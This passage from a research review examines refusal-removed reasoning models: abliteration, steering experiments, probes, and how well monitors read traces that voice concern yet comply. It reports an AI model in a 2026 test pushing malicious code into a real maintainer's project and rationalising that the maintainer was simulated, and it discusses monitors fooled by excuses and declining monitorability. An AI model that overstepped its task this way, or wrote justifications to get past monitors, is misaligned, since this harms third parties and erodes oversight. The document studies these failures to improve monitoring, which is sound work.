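The second step avoids handwritten edits, which Macar and colleagues found unreliable. The third step lets the model finish its trace because a warning could affect the response by leading to further reasoning, which forcing a final response would cut off.

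If the effects are modest, the experiment would need to be larger than those on unaltered models. When compliance is around 50 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point change requires about 400 runs per condition, compared with about 100 for a 20-point change. Pooling many prompts would help, provided the analysis keeps warnings separate from justifications.

The same researchers should also run the test on the unaltered model, and compare sentences at points where both versions are about equally likely to comply. Abliteration makes compliance nearly certain on most prompts, so the share of stance changes with no measurable effect could rise even if the model still uses its safety deliberation as before on requests where its decision is still uncertain. If safety sentences affected the unaltered model at the matched points but not the altered one, that would be good evidence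 that abliteration had made them vestigial. If they had no effect in either version, as may often be the case in distilled models, the deliberation was probably already inert before abliteration.

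## Measurements and interventions on hidden states

When a refusal-removed model writes that a request is illegal and then helps, it may still represent the request as harmful internally, or it may only be producing a phrase that usually follows such requests. Resampling can show whether that statement affects the answer, but not which of these is happening. To find out, researchers have to measure the model's hidden states, or change them and see how the answer changes.

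### Recognising harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their tendency to refuse it. The models were chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model.

Models refuse most harmful requests, so ordinary examples can't show whether a hidden state reflects harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" (a trading strategy). The hidden states of these examples mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they mostly grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

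To measure recognition, the researchers calculated

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)],

where h is the hidden state at the end of the request. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1, with 0 for directions at right angles. A positive score means that the request looks more like a typical harmful request than a harmless one. Among harmful requests that the unaltered models accepted, the score was positive for 94 per cent in Llama 2, but only 59 per cent in Llama 3 and 55 per cent in Qwen2. So the models often complied despite registering harm, but in many other cases this measure found no sign that they had registered it.

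The causal test used steering, adding a direction to the model's hidden states while it runs. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 per cent. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmful request was therefore "Certainly", which sounds like agreement. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

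The researchers applied the two directions to different parts of the input, which could explain part of the difference. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect when applied only to the request, so they applied it to the whole input, including the question. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, also got mixed results from this kind of test. Steering towards harm reversed 33 per cent of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it reversed 23 per cent at first, but none in a stricter test that matched steering strength and used a random direction for comparison.

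### Whether recognition survives the removal of refusals

If the two directions are nearly at right angles, abliteration should leave most of the harm signal in place. If a harmfulness direction has length 1 and its cosine with the refusal direction is c, the abliteration formula given earlier leaves it with length √(1 − c²). In Llama 2, c was about 0.1, so 99.5 per cent of the length would remain. If c were 0.5, 87 per cent would remain, and if the directions were identical, nothing would. However, the model's later computations might depend on the deleted component in ways that the cosine doesn't capture.

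Tests on altered chat models partly support the idea. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests outside the training set, but their harm scores for those requests hardly changed.

Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction from two chat models and measured how well they judged right and wrong, a skill related to recognising harmful requests but not the same. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, refusals fell from 25 per cent to zero, but accuracy on the moral judgements fell only from 75 to 73 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, whereas deleting random directions left it at about 75 per cent. Removing refusals can therefore damage moral judgement in some models, possibly including the distilled DeepSeek model from the Llama family.

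There is less evidence from reasoning models. In the unaltered gpt-oss-20b, Reblitz-Richardson found that hidden states at the end of the request separated harmful from harmless requests very well, with the two averages about five standard deviations apart. This harmfulness direction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction measured later. Within the trace, harm and refusal overlapped more, with a cosine of 0.49. These results are correlational and come from a model with its refusals intact. *HARC* (2026) extends the separation between harmfulness and refusal directions to five model families, but finds that they diverge only in certain layers, and its main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are not reasoning models.

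The closest causal evidence is the experiment by Yong and Bach described earlier, on reasoning models that had lost their refusals through harmless training. Pushing the models' hidden states towards perceived harm brought refusals back. It is therefore plausible that an abliterated reasoning model still recognises harm, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Arguments can also change how much harm a model registers. Zhao and colleagues calculated harm scores for attacks that had succeeded against unaltered chat models. The score stayed positive for 91 to 100 per cent of the attacks that added strings of nonsense, but for only 42 to 75 per cent of those that used persuasive arguments. An excuse in a model's own trace might likewise make the request register as less harmful. Such an excuse would have little effect on compliance in a model that complies whether or not it registers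 harm.

### Steering with the trace kept, removed or rewritten

Yang and colleagues combined steering with changes to the trace, which let them separate the effect of altered activations from that of the words. They gave the distilled DeepSeek Llama model 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused when unaltered. They calculated one refusal direction from hidden states at the end of the prompt and another from those at the end of the trace, then subtracted one of the two from the model's activations as it ran. This temporary change resembles abliteration, but it subtracts a fixed amount instead of deleting a component.

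| Steering against refusal | Trace | Compliance (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original | 0 |
| Direction from end of prompt | Original | 39 |
| Direction from end of trace | Original | 43 |
| Direction from end of prompt | None | 70 |
| Direction from end of prompt | Rewritten under steering | 94 |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48 |

When the researchers steered the model's activations but kept the original trace, the model still refused 61 of the 100 requests (57 with the other direction, a difference well within chance). When they removed the trace and steered in the same way, it refused only 30, so the trace seems to have helped the model keep refusing. But they didn't test the model with neither steering nor a trace, so we don't know how often it would have complied just because it had to answer without reasoning first. That unfamiliar format could account for some of the 31-point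 rise in compliance.

The rise from 39 to 94 per cent shows that a steered model often refuses when it has to continue from its old reasoning, but almost never when it can write a new trace under steering. Ordinary use of an abliterated model is most like the second case, because the edit is active from the start.

The 48 per cent result is the clearest evidence that the words in the trace matter. The researchers took the traces written under steering, turned the steering off and had the model respond. Only the text differed from the baseline, yet nearly half the refusals disappeared. In the caution-direction experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, altered activations might have carried over into the response. That couldn't have happened here, because the model read the new trace without steering.

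Steering still added to the effect of the words, since compliance was 94 per cent with both present. If the two had overturned refusals independently, we would expect about 68 per cent (1 − 0.61 × 0.52), so they appear to reinforce each other.

These results show that a trace that led to refusal can weaken the effect of a change in activations, and that a compliant trace can produce part of that effect. They don't show that the safety deliberation is responsible, because Yang and colleagues never removed individual safety sentences. They also didn't check whether all the steered traces lacked ethical justifications, as the ones they inspected did.

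Other differences between the traces could explain the effect. When asked for a defamatory article about a US president, the unsteered model wrote near the start of its trace that "the user is asking me" for it, then considered the ethics. The steered model began "I need to write" the article, then chose a president. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that this same change of opening could switch the model between refusing and complying.

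Not all of the original traces argued for refusing. In a printed example about breaking into a company's network, the unsteered trace was mostly planning, with a few remarks about legality towards the end. After this trace, the unaltered model refused and the steered model complied. If many of the 39 overturned refusals had traces like this, steering may have worked mainly where the trace had already worked out most of the answer. Comparing the 39 traces with the other 61 would test this.

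The exact percentages deserve some caution because they all come from one model, and the researchers took the best result across layers, which favours high numbers. They also used greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Each request therefore had a single outcome, and a nearly certain refusal counted the same as one barely more likely than compliance.

Their classifier agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of 50 responses, correctly identifying 88 per cent of the compliant ones and 84 per cent of the refusals. Correcting for these error rates would change the compliance rates from 39, 48 and 70 per cent to about 32, 44 and 75 per cent, leaving their order the same. But one printed example of compliance, a response about disabling antivirus software, only listed general methods and then recommended learning about defence instead.

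The direction may also reflect harmfulness as well as refusal, because Yang and colleagues calculated it from refused harmful requests and harmless ones, which differ in both. Subtracting it may have weakened the model's recognition of harm, which could explain the missing ethical justifications. A direction calculated only from harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would better test the effect of removing refusal while leaving recognition of harm intact.

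### The refusal cliff

In some models, a signal associated with refusal lasts through the trace until the last few tokens, where it drops. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) calls this drop the refusal cliff. The paper studied ten reasoning models, none of which had been altered to remove refusals. Five, including QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The other five were distilled models: three from DeepSeek and two RealSafe models, which had extra safety training.

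The researchers trained a probe of the form

refusal score = σ(W·h + b),

where h is a hidden state, W and b are learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The training examples were refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, with each hidden state taken at the very end of the trace. The probe was more than 95 per cent accurate on held-out examples. The researchers then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace.

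In the poorly aligned models, including the two smaller distilled DeepSeek models, the refusal score rose and then levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It fell sharply at the marker that closes the trace, just before the model gave a harmful answer. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and in such models the score sometimes rose at the end.

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses, but it could equally be recognition of harm. The probe's two classes differed in harmfulness as well as in refusal, so a high score in the middle of a trace may only mean that the text is about something harmful. The researchers also trained the probe at the end of the trace, so its scores are less reliable on the plateau. If the plateau does reflect recognition of harm, a poorly aligned model detects harm throughout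 its reasoning but never decides to refuse. That would fit the separation that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models.

The closing marker is the same in every trace, so the drop must depend on what came before it. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Yin and colleagues applied the probe to each head's output separately and found a small number of heads that pushed strongly against refusal. When they switched off 3 per cent of the heads, harmful answers fell below 10 per cent. Before any intervention, the two smaller distilled DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to 31 or 32 per cent of a set of plain harmful requests, and to 19 and 38 per cent of a set disguised to get past safety training.

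The fall in harmful answers is stronger evidence than the rise in refusal scores, which is almost guaranteed when the probe that produces the scores also selects the heads. But fewer harmful answers could mean that the models had become cautious about everything, or that their output had deteriorated. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that switching off many heads can make the text collapse. Testing the models on harmless requests and switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would help rule out these explanations.

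The models seem to have kept much of their capacity to refuse. When Yin and colleagues retrained the two distilled models on 700 safety examples, chosen as those on which the refusal score had dropped most, harmful answers to the plain requests fell to 5 and 3 per cent. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples lowered the rates to 2.5 and 1 per cent. Choosing examples by the size of the drop may not have been essential, though, since Yong and Bach achieved a similar recovery in another model with only 50 examples.

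When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short, the cliff shrank and refusals became more common. Yang and colleagues instead got more compliance when they removed the trace, but they were also steering the model, and they tested only requests it always refused, so the reasoning they removed had ended in refusal. Yin and colleagues included requests that led to harmful answers, where the reasoning may have favoured complying. Removing a trace can raise or lower compliance, depending on what the trace contains.

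### Early decisions and late drops

The cliff suggests that compliance is settled at the end of the trace, but Ri and colleagues could often predict refusal from the first token, which suggests a decision made before thinking. If compliance is already settled by the first token, a probe that really measures refusal should give a low score throughout, and stopping the reasoning early should make little difference. If compliance is settled only at the end, the score should stay high until the closing marker, and stopping early should produce more refusals.

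Each account may be right about different models. Ri and colleagues studied Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-8B. Yin and colleagues found almost no cliff in Phi-4-Reasoning or Qwen3-Thinking, and found the clearest cliffs in other models, such as the distilled ones from DeepSeek.

The outcome could also be settled early in a model that shows a late drop in refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the trace often settles the outcome in the distilled DeepSeek Llama model, which also has a refusal cliff. The opening may lead the model to start planning, and the attention heads at the closing marker may then respond to the plan. Yin and colleagues did not identify which earlier words these heads respond to, so the cause could be a plan, an excuse or something else. Probes trained at several points in the trace would show when the outcome becomes predictable. Training them only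 on harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would avoid confusing refusal with harm.

In gpt-oss-20b, at least, text added after the trace begins can evidently still change whether the model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the trace of the unaltered model. An argument that the request was harmful made it refuse all seven harmless requests tested. An argument that the request was innocent made it comply with six of ten harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and with five of ten in a repeat. The samples are tiny, and the model did not write the arguments itself.

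In the same experiment, the model's hidden states moved along the refusal direction towards compliance as the argument for innocence got stronger. About one in five random directions showed a shift at least as large, so the shift alone doesn't show how the argument worked. This problem is common when measuring hidden states, because new text changes them in many ways at once. A shift along a refusal or harmfulness direction means little without a comparison to random directions.

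One way to test whether an abliterated model's warnings reflect recognised harm is to probe for harmfulness at the end of the request, before the model has written anything, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. This would work better than probing at the warning itself, where the probe might just respond to the warning's words. A probe built on the refusal direction would be misleading, because abliteration removes that direction and would lower the score even if the model still recognised harm. If the harm score still separated the pairs after abliteration, and higher scores went with more warnings in the trace, the warnings would probably reflect recognition of harm, even if replacing them didn't change the answer.

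## What a monitor can conclude from a trace that warns and then complies

Most monitors read only text, so they can't probe a model's hidden states for signs that it recognises harm. In a refusal-removed model, a warning in the trace can be good evidence that the request is harmful and fair evidence that the model recognises the harm, but it is poor evidence that the model won't comply.

### An invented example

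Suppose a model whose refusals have been removed receives 1,000 requests, 40 of them harmful, and answers all 1,000. Its traces contain warnings about 24 of the harmful requests and 48 of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

| Trace | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voices concern | 24 | 48 |
| Voices no concern | 16 | 912 |

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever it finds concern in a trace catches 24 of the 40 harmful requests, or 60 per cent. It also raises 48 false alarms, so only 33 per cent of its 72 alarms are correct. The alarms are still useful, because only 4 per cent of all requests are harmful, and a request that triggers an alarm is about eight times as likely to be harmful as the average request. When the trace voices no concern, the chance of harm falls to 1.7 per cent, but these cases include 16 harmful answers.

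The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If only 4 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the model voiced concern at the same rates, fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

Now suppose the monitor treats concern as a sign that the model is being careful. It clears 24 harmful answers, more than half of the total. Someone who developed the monitor on the original model could easily make this mistake. If the original model voiced concern about 36 of the same 40 requests and refused 33 of those, concern would have preceded a refusal 92 per cent of the time. After the alteration it never does, even if the sentences look the same.

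The example also gives some evidence that the model recognizes harmful requests. Its traces contain concerns about 60 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so it must be responding to something that distinguishes them. That might only be alarming words, though, and some warnings aren't about the request. Traces from the abliterated DeepSeek models, for instance, sometimes contained warnings about the risk of getting caught.

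A monitor that can read both the request and the trace may not need the warning to tell that the request is harmful. The warning then helps only when it mentions something the monitor missed. This is probably uncommon when a user openly asks for something harmful. The warning matters more when a model works on a long task and the harm comes from a step the model chose itself.

### Predicting the response from the trace

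In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how well monitors could predict whether a response would be safe. They used three s1.1 models and two distilled DeepSeek models, whose refusals nobody had deliberately removed. In one example, an s1.1 model acknowledged in its trace that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions.

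Each monitor received a harmful request and the model's trace, but not the response. Some monitors read the text of the trace, including language models, trained classifiers and people. The alternative was a linear probe that used the model's hidden states during the trace. The researchers scored predictions of safe responses by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of "safe" predictions that are correct and recall is the share of safe responses that the monitor identifies.

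The baseline was a random guesser, which scored 0.27 for the smallest s1.1 model because about 27 per cent of that model's responses were safe. A monitor that called every response safe would do better, with a recall of 1, a precision of 0.27 and an F1 of 0.43. In the table below, the first column of scores gives the F1 of such a monitor for each model, and the other columns give results on StrongREJECT requests. The text readers in the table were GPT-4.1-nano and several trained classifiers.

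| Model | Calling every response safe | Best text reader | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-7B | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| s1.1-14B | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The text-based monitors did only a little better than a monitor that called everything safe, except on s1.1-14B. Some classifiers predicted a harmful response whenever they found harmful content in the trace. This often failed because traces that looked safe could lead to harmful responses, and traces that looked harmful could lead to safe ones.

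The probe had the highest F1 for all five models, but F1 depends on the threshold a monitor sets for calling a response safe. On a measure that covers all thresholds, the probe was clearly ahead only for s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B. It roughly tied with the best text reader for s1.1-14B and the distilled Qwen model. For the distilled Llama model, the probe scored 0.54 and the best text reader scored 0.61. Even at an F1 of 0.69, if precision and recall were equal, 31 of every 100 responses that the probe predicted to be safe would be harmful.

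Chan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 60 examples, in which the probe beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none. In interviews afterwards, they appeared to have relied on superficial features, such as the length of the trace. People who read traces by hand could easily make the same mistake with warnings.

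The probe could make some predictions before the model finished thinking. For two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, its F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 with none of the trace to between 0.75 and 0.80 with all of it. The researchers judged that it needed about half the trace to be reliable. In a harder test, the probe had to predict the response 50 sentences ahead. Its F1 was between 0.50 and 0.60 after 30 to 40 sentences, but only 0.35 to 0.40 after five or fewer. An early prediction would let a monitor stop the model before it wrote a harmful response.

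These results probably overstate how useful such predictions would be for a thoroughly abliterated model. The abliterated gpt-oss-20b refused only 3.5 per cent of the broad set of prompts described earlier, so a monitor that ignored the trace and always predicted no refusal would have been right 96.5 per cent of the time. For such a model, the monitor should assume compliance and focus on whether the request is harmful.

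### Monitors that accept the model's excuses

Showing a monitor the trace as well as the response can also make it worse at judging the response. Howe and Carroll (2025) showed this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to write its reasoning before answering, and used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests. They then added a constitution to its instructions that told it to consider the user's intent and the risks of answering. Four parallel experiments were unrelated to safety. In one, they rewarded a model for choosing immediate payoffs, then told it to prefer later ones.

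As training went on, the models followed their constitutions less and wrote motivated reasoning more often. In one trace, a model argued that a racist essay would benefit society because people's anger would raise awareness and lead to change.

The monitor was an untrained copy of the same Llama model. It judged whether a response followed the constitution, first without the trace and then with it. Howe and Carroll counted how often the monitor correctly flagged a violation from the response alone but approved the same response after reading the trace. This count rose during training in all five tasks.

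The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the excuses became more persuasive, because the models also violated their constitutions more often as training progressed, which gave the monitor more chances to change a correct verdict. We also can't tell whether access to the trace made the monitor worse overall without knowing how many violations it caught only after reading the trace. The researchers ran each experiment once, and some verdicts may have changed by chance.

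A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did much better. It reasoned before giving its verdict and was misled in this way on at most 2 of about 60 test examples, however long the model had trained. With so few examples, the true rate could still be above 10 per cent. Howe and Carroll warn that monitoring everything with a large model would be too expensive. A cheap monitor could pass difficult cases to a larger one, but it is unlikely to do so if it has accepted the excuse.

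The researchers also used Gemini to recognise motivated reasoning, a different task from judging the response. One researcher rated 50 traces on the same five-point scale, matching Gemini's rating exactly on 27 and coming within one point on 46. All 50 came from the task about immediate and later payoffs, so Gemini may have been less accurate on harmful requests. The small Llama model was bad at recognising motivated reasoning. Two other large models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused to rate most of the traces about harmful requests, so safety training can prevent a monitor from rating the traces it is meant to check.

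Motivated reasoning seems to matter less in the monitoring tests by Khursheed and colleagues. Monitors missed more of the constitution-trained models' reward hacks in those tests, mainly because those models hacked on different tasks.

One precaution would be to judge the response first without the trace, then use the trace only to add suspicion. In the invented example, the monitor could still use the 24 warnings as alarms, but not to clear an answer. The drawback is more false alarms, because a genuine innocent explanation in the trace could no longer clear a harmless response.

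### Concern about harm during a real attack

Models with their refusals intact can also express concern and then do harm. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools and repeated it with other models. Nobody had altered these models to remove refusals, but the researchers switched off separate classifiers that screen for cybersecurity misuse.

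Researchers restarted each model from a summary of the earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that relied on such reasoning to detect attacks would have missed the other 43 to 89 per cent, and if it had taken the reasoning as a sign of restraint, it would have cleared the rest as well.

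The range was higher in a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, where reasoning about real-world harm appeared in 40 per cent of Mythos 5's attacking runs and 99 per cent of those by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of all its runs, Astra in 32 per cent, and the other models in at most 8 per cent. The two models that attacked most often were therefore the least and most likely to express concern when they did. Astra's results are harder to interpret, because it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have behaved differently for that reason.

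We can't tell from percentages taken only from attacking runs whether concern made an attack less likely. The reasons models gave for stopping help a little. Some models, including Opus 5 and Astra, mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the scope of the task, while Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles. Concern may therefore be a better sign of restraint in some models than in others, and a monitor would have to learn how reliable it is for each model. Even in Astra, concern was unreliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK institute found that the model considered the scope of its task in every run of a selected subset but still often went beyond it.

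The investigation also tested whether Mythos 5 recognised the harm. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued attacking in every run, including those with all 16 clarifications. In 3 of 25 further runs, it continued despite an explicit instruction in the summary not to attack. The model could evidently recognise the harm when questioned, whether or not it wrote about harm while working.

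A monitor could use direct questions of this kind, but a question may prompt a judgement that the model never made while working. The answers can also become less reliable over time. As Mythos 5 continued its attack, it increasingly claimed that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence mostly pointed the other way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one they observed supported the claim that the maintainer was not a real person. One common argument was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which is normal for human developers who use such tools.

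These arguments closely resemble the excuses in refusal-removed models, though the apparent motive was to finish an assigned task. They could also mislead real monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified.

### Why an inert warning can still be informative

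Traces can be worth reading even if some of their sentences don't affect the outcome. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why traces may reveal harmful behaviour. The first is necessity. A model performs only a fixed number of computing steps for each token, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text it writes. If the most dangerous behaviour requires long planning, some of that planning should appear in the trace. The second is propensity, which means that models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to.

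Whether a model reasons about safety after its refusals have been removed depends mostly on its tendency to do so, because it can answer an illegal request without mentioning the law. Some altered models go straight to the task. Planning is more likely to be necessary, at least for difficult requests, and it is also more common. In *HarmThoughts*, planning sentences far outnumbered safety-preserving ones. A monitor should therefore look for plans as well as warnings.

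A warning can indicate that a request is harmful even if the model would have answered identically without it, because both the warning and the answer depend on the request. There is some evidence that safety deliberation may not affect the answer, since Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance in unaltered models had no significant effect on the outcome. In the invented example, deleting every warning might leave all 1,000 answers unchanged, but the monitor would then miss the 24 harmful requests it had caught.

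A sentence that affects the model's answer can also mislead the monitor. For example, an excuse might make the model more likely to comply and also lead the monitor to judge a harmful request innocent. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing monitorability partly by changing the trace and checking whether the final output changes. If it rarely does, they argue, the reasoning may be more of a performance. A warning that no longer affects the answer would score low on this test, even if it reliably accompanied harmful requests. Researchers should therefore measure how well warnings indicate harm separately from how much they affect the answer.

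If a model's compliance doesn't depend on the warnings in its trace, later training could remove them without making the model less able to help. A trace without warnings is therefore not strong evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about any task that a model can complete without reasoning in text, since the trace may look harmless while the relevant computation happens outside it.

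### Whether warnings will remain in traces

Safety deliberation may survive the removal of refusals partly because models have so far had little control over their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes tests of 13 unaltered models. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models followed these instructions in only 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of their traces. They often kept breaking an instruction after detecting that they had broken it.

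A model that can't easily leave a word out of its trace when told to may also keep writing warnings after it is altered to comply. This is an inference, because OpenAI tested whether models follow such instructions, not how their traces change when their refusals are removed. Training can also change a trace without giving the model deliberate control over it. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for harmful answers, most of its traces before those answers contained no sign that it had noticed a problem.

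Not every leading model still has low controllability, either. Forkast, a news site, reports that controllability rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, and was fairly confident that no significant pressure came from grading the traces directly. The increase coincided with a greater ability to do tasks without written reasoning, but OpenAI had not established the cause.

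OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, that the model's "monitorability has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. It found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. Most of the evidence that the model could escape detection came from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. In its other tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. Lower monitorability makes misbehaviour harder to detect, but it doesn't mean that the model misbehaves more often.

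OpenAI measured monitorability with three kinds of monitor: one that saw the trace but not the model's actions, one that saw the actions but not the trace, and a "full-context" monitor that saw both. Monitorability also declined for the full-context monitor. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

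The tests also indicate when a monitor needs the trace. Highly destructive actions would usually be clear enough without it, but it is much harder to tell an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance by looking only at what the model did. A harmful answer to a user's request is usually more like a destructive action, because the monitor can read the harmful content directly. For most models whose refusals have been removed, losing the warnings would therefore matter less than losing the responses.

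### What carries over from small altered models

The finding most likely to apply to other models is that a model can express concern in its trace and still comply. It holds for abliterated models, models that lost their refusals through other training, and frontier models with their safety training intact. A monitor for any of them should judge the response or action directly, even when the trace discusses the risks convincingly.

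How often a warning precedes a harmful answer in one model doesn't show how often it will in another. Abliteration weakens a model's refusals, so a warning may precede a harmful answer almost every time, while in an unaltered model the same warning may still precede a refusal in most cases. The proportion also varies among frontier models, as the differences between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 suggest. Anyone setting up a monitor would need examples of harmful answers, refusals and harmless requests from the particular model.

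Results on how easily excuses persuade a monitor are also hard to extend to frontier models. Small models' excuses are often weak, and in the experiment by Howe and Carroll the larger monitor was much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter model it judged. A company may have only weaker or similarly capable models to monitor its strongest model with. A frontier model's excuses may also depend on technical details that are hard to check, as some of Mythos 5's did.

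Outside monitoring also depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts a model can read every trace and stop a response before it reaches the user. But someone who downloads a model whose refusals have been removed can run it privately, where no outside monitor will see the warning.
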